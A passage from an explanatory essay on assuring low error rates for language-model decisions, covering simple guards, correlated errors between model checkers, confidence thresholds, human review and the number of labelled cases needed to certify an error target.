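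Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a good check is a car's automatic emergency brake. The main system of a self-driving car uses machine learning to interpret camera images, while the brake uses a simple sensor such as radar and equations for how vehicles move. Engineers can give strong assurance for the brake if they keep its job narrow, for instance preventing forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a set of operating conditions a micro-ODD, where ODD stands for operational design domain.

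A guard this simple may brake hard for an empty cardboard box and cause a rear-end collision. The proposed solution is a middle layer, also using machine learning, that would change lanes earlier in case the object is dangerous. This layer doesn't have to guarantee safety, because its purpose is to make the emergency brake act less often.

A company could handle refunds the same way. The model reads the customer's message and decides whether to grant a refund, but a short program pays it only if the customer's account shows the charge and the refund is no more than that charge or $200, whichever is lower. The program can't check whether the customer deserves the money, but it limits the loss from any wrong refund to $200, however confident the model was.

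The operator then writes an *assurance case*, a structured argument that connects a claim about the whole system to the evidence for it. The company might claim that wrong refunds will cost it an average of no more than $2 per refund paid. The program limits each mistake to $200, and a certified threshold limits mistakes to 1% of refunds. The evidence for the first limit is an inspection of a few lines of code, and the evidence for the second is a labelled sample. If the company changes the model, it can see that only the second limit needs new evidence.

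Operating limits work only if the system recognizes when a case falls outside them. Legion's AI in Utah must hand over to a clinician if it detects a pregnancy. A program that reads the pregnancy entry in a medical record would provide evidence separate from the model's judgment. If the model infers pregnancy from the conversation instead, the same mistake could affect both its decision to hand over and its decision about the prescription.

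Bloomfield and Rushby overstate their case when they call language models "completely unpredictable". Nobody can predict which answer will be wrong, but the error rate among answers above a confidence threshold can be quite regular. Jev's error rate, for example, was nearly the same for voice-assistant requests in English and in Portuguese. The argument for guards still holds, because it only assumes that tests can't rule out rare, serious mistakes.

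### Most language model decisions are not flight controls

Sorting messages may not require the reliability of an aircraft, but a language model with an error rate of 0.1% makes about one error in every 1,000 cases, and it can answer that many in minutes. This error rate is more than 300 billion times as high as the one required of a flight control program that handles ten inputs a second. Such a program can fail on only about three inputs in 10^15 if it is to meet the target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights.

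Butler and Finelli noted that testing becomes practical for slow systems, meaning those that receive inputs rarely, when engineers can run each test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the real system receives one input a day, the expected test time for the aviation target falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They set such systems aside because flight controls aren't slow, but this case does cover a prescription service that sees each patient once a month.

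They also pointed out that testers have to check whether each answer is right, which may take much longer than producing it. This checking is most of the work in testing language models. Deußer and colleagues could test Jev cheaply because their public datasets already had labels, but a hospital would have to pay clinicians to label its own cases.

The reply therefore succeeds for routine decisions that require an error rate of 0.1%, provided that people can agree on the right answer at a reasonable cost. It is weaker at 0.01%, where the test needs about ten times as many labels, and weaker still when an error is discovered only months later. Updates create another difficulty because, as Littlewood and Strigini observed, only a long run without failures can show that a fix added no new fault. The same is true when a provider replaces the model behind a service.

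An error rate also counts all mistakes equally. A company might tolerate one misrouted message in 1,000 but not one $20,000 refund paid to a stranger. A cap on refund amounts prevents that loss however well the model performs, so a simple safeguard can be worth having even when testing has established the average error rate.

### The arithmetic of a second check

A second check can make errors much rarer because the final error rate is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the check misses. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, an error rate of 1%. A check that misses 1% of those errors leaves ten, and the error rate falls to 0.01%. But if the check tends to fail on the same cases as the model and misses 40% of the errors, 400 remain and the rate falls only to 0.4%.

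The check also raises false alarms. If it rejects 2% of the 99,000 correct decisions, people have to review those 1,980 decisions as well as the 600 errors it catches.

Two checkers can fail on the same inputs even if they never influence each other. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version of a program fails, another is more likely to fail too. Suppose 2% of messages are ambiguous, and each of two models gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Each model then has an error rate of 1%. If the models err independently on ambiguous messages, both are wrong on a quarter of them, or 0.5% of all messages. That is fifty times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their error rates.

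### How often language models make the same mistakes

Checking an answer against a second model misses an error if both models give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

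These figures aren't miss rates, because the second model may get the question right. If it is wrong on half the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the first model's errors.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, so using a checker from another company should help. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Company names may also be a poor guide to how similar two models' errors are. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking a Google model to one from Writer, yet the two gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

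Later studies point the same way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured the correlation between the errors of nine models acting as judges, and that 2026 study found an average of 0.39. Under a standard formula, n judges whose errors have correlation ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges, which here is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independence would predict fewer than one item in the whole set.

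A correlation of 0.39 closely matches the pessimistic example above. If two judges each have an error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the second judge is wrong on e + ρ × (1 − e) of the items the first gets wrong. When e is 1%, that is about 40%. This assumes that the correlation stays the same at lower error rates, but every judge in the study was wrong on at least 5% of items. Two judges can also be wrong in different ways, so some joint errors would show up as disagreements.

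Adding more models soon stops helping. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found an error correlation of 0.59 between models, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. An audit suggested that wrong reference answers were not the main cause of the correlation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't identify which one.

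How much models' errors overlap depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all the models tested failed the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics benchmark, so no method of choosing among their answers could get those problems right. In a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models that had answered the whole set.

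*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides the best evidence for using another model as a check. It tested whether models can tell if an AI agent's work meets a list of written requirements. The errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors made by either of two models, and the two err equally often, a second model would miss 28% of the first one's errors on research and 34% on coding. This would be a useful improvement, reducing a 1% error rate to about 0.3%, but reaching 0.1% would require a checker that misses at most one error in ten.

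An operator can measure a check's miss rate by running the check on known errors and counting how many it misses. A sample of 10,000 labelled decisions with a 1% error rate contains about 100 errors, which is enough to distinguish a miss rate of 40% from one of 10%, but not to establish a miss rate as low as 1%. That would take about 300 known errors, all of them caught. Certifying the combined system is usually simpler, because its measured error rate already includes any errors that the model makes and the check misses.

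### Asking the same model twice

The easiest way to get a second opinion on a model's answer is to ask the same model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) had five open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions, then asked each whether its own answer was right and used the probability of "true" as a confidence score. It compared this score with one already available from the model's first pass, based on the average log-probability of the words in the chosen option. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 means that a score ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

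| Model | Science exam questions: first pass | Science exam questions: self-check | Common misconceptions: first pass | Common misconceptions: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion | not given here | worse than first pass | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | not given here | slightly better | 0.562 | 0.363 |

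The self-check was much more useful on the science questions, where many errors may be slips that a second check can catch. On the misconceptions, TinyLlama tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. Summing the log-probabilities from the first pass, instead of averaging them, often gave the better score on these questions and needed no second request. Self-checks may be more accurate in larger models than in these small ones, but a model that has learned a popular falsehood is unlikely to reject it when asked again.

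### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model

In a cascade, a cheap model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model with its own threshold. Suppose the cheap model accepts 6,000 of 10,000 messages and the stronger one accepts 3,000 of the remaining 4,000. Coverage rises from 60% to 90%. If each model's selective risk is at most 1%, the whole system's is too, because it is a weighted average of the two. The operator can certify each threshold with a failure probability of 2.5%, for a total of at most 5%, as long as the labelled cases used for the stronger model are ones the cheap model would pass to it.

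A cascade saves reviewers' time, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes, because they are never passed to the stronger model. Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave Jev its answers to narrower questions only where its confidence was low, and some confident mistakes remained. To catch them, the second check has to cover accepted answers too, or at least those where a mistake would be serious.

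### Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement

A program can check some answers exactly. When a customer writes that the company charged her twice in March, a lookup in the payment records shows whether it did. A calculation shows whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total. For software written by a language model, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a verification tool try to prove the code correct. If the proof fails, the tool can sometimes produce a counterexample, which goes back to the model for another attempt.

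These checks can also fail, for example because a record is outdated or a program has a bug, but the causes have little to do with what confuses a language model. The same is true of code that applies written rules, as in Li and colleagues' test.

An exact check catches only the kinds of error it covers. If 60% of a system's errors concern amounts and dates, and a lookup catches all of those and nothing else, a 1% error rate falls to 0.4%, the same as with the second model that misses 40% of errors. But with the lookup, the operator knows which kinds of error remain and can add another check or send those cases to a person. For a prescription renewal, a database can confirm the drug, the dose and the date of the last prescription, but not that the patient has described her symptoms fully.

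### Human review as a check

Human reviewers also miss errors. If they check every decision and catch 80% of the mistakes, a 1% error rate falls to 0.2%. A more accurate model may make their job harder because mistakes become rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who checks 200 decisions a day will see about one mistake in a five-day week. Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Having them decide before they see the model's answer can help, but it takes longer than approving a suggestion.

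In the first phase of Doctronic's agreement with Utah, physicians examine each renewal before it goes out, so they can stop a mistake. The later reviews, including the monthly sample, measure the system's performance after the prescription has reached the pharmacy.

The monthly sample is good at detecting a large deterioration but usually misses rare errors. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 5% of them. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the 50 reviewed renewals would have a 92% chance of including at least one error. At an error rate of 0.1%, the system would make about one wrong renewal a month, and the sample would include one only every 20 months on average.

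The physicians disagreed with 9% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months, so they evidently don't approve everything. But that figure doesn't show how many wrong renewals they accepted. Doctronic could measure this by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the review queue, without sending them to a pharmacy, and counting how many the physicians approve.

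## Do errors disappear among the most confident answers?

Checking every accepted answer costs money, and an operator could skip the checks if errors were rare enough among the most confident answers. All three views depend on how quickly the error rate falls as confidence rises. If it keeps falling as the threshold rises, a strict threshold is enough, and labelled cases can confirm this. If it levels off at 0.5%, no threshold will bring it down to 0.1%, and the operator needs other evidence.

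It depends on the task. In tests by Deußer and colleagues, Jev's most confident answers were almost free of errors on some datasets but far from error-free on others.

### Reading the top end of the curve

Overall measures don't show whether errors disappear among the most confident answers. Such errors hardly affect the expected calibration error (ECE), as explained earlier. AUROC has a similar weakness because it gives every pair of a right and a wrong answer the same weight, whatever their confidence levels.

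Two more invented models have the same AUROC, 0.95, but only one makes errors among its most confident answers. Each answers 10,000 questions and gets 500 wrong. Model C gives 450 of its wrong answers lower scores than any right answer, but the other 50 are scattered evenly among the right ones. A threshold that excludes the 450 leaves 9,550 answers with 50 errors, a rate of 0.5%. A stricter threshold doesn't lower this rate because it removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. Model D's 500 wrong answers are all mixed with the lowest-scoring tenth of its right answers, so a threshold that excludes this group leaves 8,550 answers with no errors.

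On a plot of selective risk against coverage, Model D's curve drops to zero as coverage falls, while Model C's drops to 0.5% and stays flat. With real data, the low-coverage end of the curve is hard to read because it is based on few answers, and one error can change it a lot. It is therefore better to check the counts of errors and answers than the curve.

A low error rate can also mean little when one answer is almost always right. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, used Jev to look for facts in Texas police crash reports, such as whether a driver had a medical emergency. Official records listed the rarest fact they could check in 0.43% of crashes. A program that always answered "no" would agree with those records 99.57% of the time and meet a 1% error target. Rafe and Das therefore measure errors among the reports the model flags. An operator looking for fraud or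 pregnancy should do the same, and should separately count the cases the model missed.

### Error counts at Jev's highest score

In Brom and Li's results for requests to voice assistants, Jev's errors became rarer as its confidence rose. The table groups 1,000 requests in each language by the probability Jev assigned to its answer.

| Reported probability | Portuguese answers | Wrong | Error rate | English answers | Wrong | Error rate |
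|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.97 | 181 | 47 | 26% | 138 | 33 | 24% |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 91 | 2 | 2.2% | 82 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 1.00 | 728 | 4 | 0.55% | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Errors don't disappear at a score of 1.00, but the score is clearly useful, since the error rate there is nearly fifty times lower than below 0.97. In Portuguese, accuracy at 1.00 was 99.45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.60% to 99.85%. According to TypeSafe's documentation, outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time", a claim Brom and Li reject if it is read literally. Because of Jev's rounding, a calibrated model could have an error rate of up to 0.5% at 1.00, and the results are compatible with that.

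Four errors in 728 answers are not compatible with a target error rate of 0.1%. At that rate, only about one in 150 samples of this size would contain four or more errors. Some of the apparent errors may be wrong labels, however, and even one wrong label would reduce the error count by a quarter.

A model that is more accurate overall may not make fewer errors among its most confident answers. After fine-tuning on the same kind of request, the multilingual version of Laya was more accurate than Jev in Portuguese (97.3% against 94.7%) and had a slightly higher AUROC. Yet 8 of its 896 answers with confidence of 0.97 or above were wrong (0.9%), compared with 0.7% for Jev. The difference is too small to show that Laya is worse in this range, but there is no sign that it is better.

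### When many answers share the top score

Jev's curve ends early, at a threshold of 1.00, because the scores are rounded. The unrounded scores might separate the four wrong Portuguese answers from the right ones, but the caller sees only the rounded scores.

Rounding confidence to two decimal places could discard a lot of useful information. Suppose half the answers reported as 1.00 have a true probability of 0.9995 of being right, and the other half 0.995. An operator who sees only two decimal places must accept or reject the whole group, which has an error rate of 0.275%. A third decimal place would let the operator accept only the better half, with an error rate of 0.05%.

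Jev almost never expresses complete confidence on yes/no questions, where 1.00 means a certain "yes" and 0.00 a certain "no". Rafe and Das found that in 2.4 million answers about crash reports, Jev returned 1.00 only twice and never returned 0.00. A threshold of 1.00 would therefore accept almost no answers. Jev's confidence in a "no" never exceeded 0.99, even when the report plainly didn't mention the fact in question.

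This limit makes calibration impossible for very rare facts. If a fact appears in 0.1% of reports, a calibrated model's probabilities must average 0.001, but Jev's can't average less than 0.01. Rafe and Das prove that the calibration error is at least the difference between these averages, 0.9 percentage points, however well the model ranks the reports. In this case, the scores are too cautious. Jev's "no" answers may be right 99.95% of the time, but confirming this requires labelled cases.

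### Stated confidence in frontier models

Models use only a small part of the scale when they state their confidence as a number, although the scale could in principle be as fine as the operator likes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested the flagship models of six companies on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. A typical question asked whether a fund's rules allowed it to buy more of an investment, and answering it required finding and combining information from several documents. Each model answered each question three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The table covers the harder condition, in which the folder also contained irrelevant documents.

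| Model | Error rate, all answers | Answers at 90 or above | Wrong | Error rate at 90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26.0% | 76 | 5 | 6.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 19.5% | 85 | 7 | 8.2% |
| Fable 5 | 22.1% | 81 | 9 | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 21.1% | 118 | 22 | 18.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 32.5% | 103 | 21 | 20.4% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 26.0% | 101 | 22 | 21.8% |

Qwen3.8-Max was among the less accurate models, but its stated confidence was the most informative. Keeping only answers with a confidence of 90 or more retained about 60% of its answers and cut its error rate by three quarters. The same threshold kept nearly all of GPT-5.6-sol's answers and barely lowered its error rate. When the folder contained only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro gave every answer a confidence of 90 or more, but GPT-5.6-sol got 17% of those answers wrong and Gemini-3.1-Pro got 15% wrong.

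These error rates are probably overestimates because the grading was too strict. A program marked an answer right only if it contained the expected wording or number, so it rejected some correct answers that wrote a date or an amount differently. Two of the 41 questions were also faulty. In the original scoring, 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. That share fell to about 50% in a provisional rescoring. But even if half the errors in the table were grading mistakes, the lowest error rate among answers with a confidence of 90 or above would still be around 3%.

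### Predicting their own refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether four somewhat older models could predict their own behavior. The study asked each model whether it would refuse a request and how confident it was, from 1 to 5, then made the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests ranged from harmless questions to clearly harmful ones, and each had three wordings.

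| Model | Accuracy, all predictions | Share of predictions at confidence 5 | Accuracy at confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 85.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 65.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeping only answers at the top confidence level cut the error rate from 4.3% to 1.7%. That is low enough for sorting requests at a 2% target, but about a third of the model's errors were still at the top level, and the five-level scale offers no stricter cutoff for an operator who wants fewer. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at the top level, so its confidence was almost useless for selecting answers. Llama was less accurate at the top level than it was overall.

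The figures depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, such as declining a request but offering a safer alternative. Counting only full refusals changed the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 percentage points. An error rate of 1% or less has no clear meaning until people agree on how to label partial refusals.

### A small model that is always sure

The most extreme bunching of confidence scores near the maximum comes from Apple's on-device model of about 3 billion parameters, which app developers can use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested it on factual questions and found an average stated confidence of 98.8 out of 100. The AUROC was 0.47, so a right answer was slightly less likely than a wrong one to have the higher score. About 68% of all the model's answers were both wrong and given a confidence of at least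 80. Three other small models had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, so their scores were also close to chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out the wrong answers among the confident ones, using 15 visible features including length, hedging words and stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than chance (0.5). A reviewer who approves answers because they look competent would probably do no better, so they would need to check the facts.

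### Why models are confidently wrong

Training can be expected to produce some confident errors. The log score used in the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If 95% of the texts that mention a popular myth repeat it, the model gets the lowest penalty by giving the myth a probability of 0.95. That probability is well calibrated as a prediction of the text, but far too high as an estimate of whether the myth is true. This helps explain why small models in Phalod's test were so poor at detecting their own errors on common misconceptions.

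Other errors come from the way a model produces its rating. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two 3-billion-parameter models answer three sets of factual questions and rate their answers from 0 to 99. They took wrong answers that the models had rated highly, edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have given the right answer, and traced which parts of the network responded to the change. In each model, a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, pushed the rating up, and these components were largely the same across all three sets. Removing 3,000 of the network's more than 500,000 connections eliminated about three quarters of the preference for high ratings over low ones.

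These components respond to the model's own answer more than to the truth. One model said "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, but the right answer was "politician". Across many such cases, replacing the model's answer with the right one lowered its preference for high ratings by 8.5 points on the study's scale. Replacing it with another plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered the preference by 7.7 points, and an unrelated phrase, such as "board game", by 8.7, so the model's confidence depended on the answer being its own. However, Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which the right answer lowered the rating. In some other cases it raised the rating, so the models' confidence sometimes did depend on whether the answer was right.

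A model's internal activity may predict its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) measured how often models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered each question correctly over 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity predicted that share with a correlation of 0.80. Another formula predicted the confidence the model would state. The two formulas used almost unrelated patterns of activity, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

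The mismatch was worse when the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. In a related comparison, the patterns for accuracy and confidence were weakly aligned when the model only rated its chances (similarity up to 0.26), but pointed in opposite directions when it also solved the problem (as low as −0.63). Operators who rely on verbalized scores should at least test whether asking for the score in a separate request works better.

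Models also give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model reliably got right and changed the prompt slightly. The model then got some of them wrong, in some cases with high certainty. A model that answers a question correctly in testing may therefore still get it wrong when a customer asks.

### When the right answer is missing from the list

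A typed decision model can also be confidently wrong when none of its options is right. For example, a message may belong to a department that the company forgot to list. The model still converts its raw scores for the listed options into probabilities that add up to 1. With two options, raw scores of 9 and 4 give the first a probability of 0.993. Raw scores of 2 and −3 give the same probability, because only the difference between the scores matters. If low raw scores indicated that neither option fitted, the conversion would discard that information.

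Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, measured this effect in searches of 5,183 scientific abstracts. The gap between the two highest scores predicted whether the first result was relevant better than the highest score did, with an AUROC of 0.836 against 0.764. But when they removed some of the relevant abstracts, so that some searches had no right answer, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting those searches.

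With an added option such as "none of these", a typed model can assign probability to that option when the others are all wrong, but the operator still has to check that it does. Pandey and colleagues asked Apple's model 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model was free to decline, but it gave a confident answer to 69% of them.

### What interventions have achieved

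Repeated sampling helped the Apple model most. Pandey and colleagues asked each question several times and withheld the answer if the replies disagreed. The share of false-premise questions that got a confident invented answer fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the answers given rose from 43% to 83%. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics problems, where stated confidence had scored barely above 0.5. The system was still wrong in 17% of the answers it gave, because sampling misses errors that the model repeats every time.

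Researchers have also changed the ratings from inside the network. Zhao and colleagues weakened the components that inflate confidence and reduced one model's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 on a set of factual questions. Platt scaling, the two-number correction described earlier, reached 0.008 on the same questions and also did better in the other three comparisons they report. Platt scaling needs labelled answers but no access to the model's internals.

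Better calibration may even have made this model's confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A slightly weaker version of the intervention left the ECE at 0.063, and the full version reduced it to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The Brier score improves with both calibration and separation, so the full version probably reduced the separation. An operator who needs a very low error rate would be better off with the weaker version and a threshold set on labelled cases.

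Miao and Ungar adjust the stated confidence to match the accuracy they estimate from the network's internal activity. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The adjusted rating can be no better than the internal estimate, and a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with many confident errors. Neither study reports the error rate among the most confident answers after the intervention, so we don't know whether either method would help an operator with a target error rate of 0.1%.

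### The ceiling set by the input

Brom and Li's proof that the input limits accuracy also gives the size of the limit. For each customer message, the most probable department has some probability of being correct, given only the text. This might be 0.9995 for "you charged me twice in March" and 0.5 for "please fix this". For every model and every way of choosing a threshold, a system's accuracy on the messages it accepts can't exceed the average of these probabilities over those messages. The best possible system would calculate these probabilities exactly and accept the messages with the highest ones first.

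Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages of three kinds:

| Kind of message | Number | Probability of the likeliest department | Expected errors of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4,000 | 0.9995 | 2 |
| Slightly ambiguous | 4,000 | 0.995 | 20 |
| Vague | 2,000 | 0.80 | 400 |

A perfect model would be wrong on 4.2% of all messages. With a target error rate of 1%, it could accept all clear and slightly ambiguous messages and a few of the vague ones. With a target of 0.1%, it could accept the 4,000 clear messages and only 500 others, for a coverage of 45%. A real model would do worse, because it would make avoidable mistakes and misjudge which messages are clear.

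A human reviewer who sees only the message faces the same ceiling, so sending vague messages to a clerk reduces errors only if the clerk can look up the customer's account or ask the customer a question. Adding the account record to the model's input also raises the ceiling. Coarser options can raise it too. If the company merges billing and refunds into one department, messages that could belong to either become easy to route. According to Brom and Li, only more information and coarser options can raise the ceiling. Training, calibration and better thresholds can only bring a system closer to it.

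### Too few right answers to select from

A model's overall accuracy also limits its accuracy on the cases the system accepts. If the model gets a fraction p of all cases right and the system accepts a fraction c, accuracy on the accepted cases can't exceed p/c. Kotte's formula expressed this limit as a minimum share of cases to abstain on.

This limit can be severe in diagnosing rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues gave language models lists of patients' findings, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for the most likely diseases. Of the 2,000 patients, 939 had an ultra-rare disease, which affects fewer than about one person in 100,000. The table shows how often each system's first suggestion was right for these patients, and the best accuracy it could reach on a tenth of them.

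| System | First suggestion right | Highest possible accuracy at 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.6% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.3% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 46% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 7.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 22.4% | 100% |

Eight small models that a hospital could run on its own computers got very few ultra-rare cases right. Even if a perfect confidence score had chosen which tenth of these cases to answer, each model would have been wrong on more than half of them. The best of the eight, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 39% of the time on less rare diseases, which is high enough to avoid this limit. A hospital that checked only the average over all its patients might miss the problem.

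Actual confidence scores fell well short of the limit. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's scores ranked its right answers above its wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but in the 16% of ultra-rare cases where it was most confident, it was right only 16% of the time, out of a possible 27%. Llama gave its top confidence score to 92% of the cases, so its scores couldn't be used to select a smaller group.

To be right 99.9% of the time on a tenth of the cases, a model must get at least 9.99% of all cases right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes this test, but that shows only that the target is not impossible. Nothing in the study suggests that the model comes close to that 99.9% accuracy.

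Jiang and colleagues did better with a different kind of program, a search tool that compares a patient's findings with stored profiles of 8,553 diseases. Its first suggestion was right for 25.6% of the ultra-rare cases. On the tenth of cases with the widest gap between the first and second suggestions, it was right about 80% of the time. Those figures may be too high, because the patient records and the disease profiles partly come from the same publications. A stricter control for this overlap reduced overall accuracy to as little as 5.2%.

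The gap also helped when a tool's top scores were tied. Exomiser, which doctors use to find the gene behind a rare disease, was right for 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases when it had only the patient's findings. So many cases shared its highest score that the score couldn't pick out the best tenth. Selecting a tenth of the cases by the gap instead raised accuracy on that tenth to 29.0%. If many cases tie for a system's highest confidence score, its operator should therefore check whether the system returns anything else that could break the ties.

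### Measuring the top of the scale

Published benchmarks can't tell an operator where the errors level off on a particular task. To find out, the operator needs to label the cases that the system would accept:

1. Collect a random sample of real cases and record each score with as many decimals as the provider returns.
2. Sort the cases by score and divide the top half into five equal bands. Keep tied cases together, since no threshold can separate them.
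3. Have people label every case in those bands without seeing the model's answer, and count the errors in each band.
4. Ask a second person to examine each error and decide whether the label was wrong, the input was unclear or the model made an avoidable mistake.

Suppose each confidence band has 10,000 cases and the error counts, from the lowest band to the highest, are 60, 31, 14, 6 and 2. Errors fall quickly as confidence rises, and a threshold that accepts only the top two bands has an error rate of 0.04%. If the counts are instead 60, 52, 49, 51 and 50, raising the threshold past the second band reduces coverage but leaves the error rate at about 0.5%.

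The company can use the second person's findings to decide what to do about the remaining errors. If most of them come from messages like "please fix this", the company should collect more information before deciding where to send the message. If the messages are clear and the model still sends them to the wrong department, a better model or an independent check could catch the errors.

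## How many labelled cases does a low error rate require?

Labelling 50,000 cases, as in that example, shows where errors level off. An operator who only wants to check whether one threshold meets its target needs far fewer cases, and can find the minimum with a short calculation.

Suppose a share r of the accepted answers is wrong, and the errors are independent. The probability that n accepted answers contain no errors is (1 − r)^n. The operator wants n to be large enough that this would happen at most 5% of the time:

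(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − r), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r).

| Target error rate | Accepted cases needed, with no errors | Rule of three | Bayesian version | Labelling time at one minute per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 58 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 298 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 2,994 | 50 hours |
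| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | 29,955 | 499 hours |

The third column uses the approximation that n is about 3/r, which holds for small r because ln(1 − r) is then almost exactly −r, and ln(0.05) is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n cases contain no errors, an operator can claim an error rate below 3/n, so 500 error-free cases support a claim of an error rate below 0.6%.

The Bayesian version first treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n cases without an error, the probability that the true rate exceeds r is (1 − r)^(n + 1), so the operator needs one fewer case than in the non-Bayesian version. Brom and Li trace this calculation to Richard Price's appendix to Thomas Bayes's essay of 1763. The starting assumption is pessimistic because it gives an error rate below 0.1% a probability of only 0.1% before any testing. A more favorable assumption would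 reduce the number of labels needed, but the operator would have to justify it with the kind of prior evidence that Littlewood and Strigini found weak.

### The chance that a good system passes

These minimums apply only if the sample contains no errors, and a system that meets its target will often make at least one. The table shows how often three tests for a 0.1% target would pass systems with true error rates below 0.1%. A system with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% would pass each test about 5% of the time.

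| Test | True error rate 0.01% | True error rate 0.02% | True error rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 accepted cases, no errors | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| About 10,500 accepted cases, at most 5 errors | 99.9% | 98% | 57% |
| About 19,400 accepted cases, at most 12 errors | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% |

A system with half the permitted error rate fails the smallest test nearly 80% of the time. With 10,500 labels, it still passes only a little over half the time. If its true error rate were 0.09%, the operator would need roughly 600,000 accepted cases for an 80% chance of passing.

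Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, found the same pattern at a much looser target. They calculated that, for an 80% chance of passing a test with a 10% target, each of fifty groups needs 450 accepted cases if the true error rate is 5% and 13,407 if it is 9%. An operator who can't get enough labels may therefore do better with a stricter threshold, if it does reduce the error rate. The system would accept fewer cases, but the test would need fewer labels because the true error rate would be further below the target.

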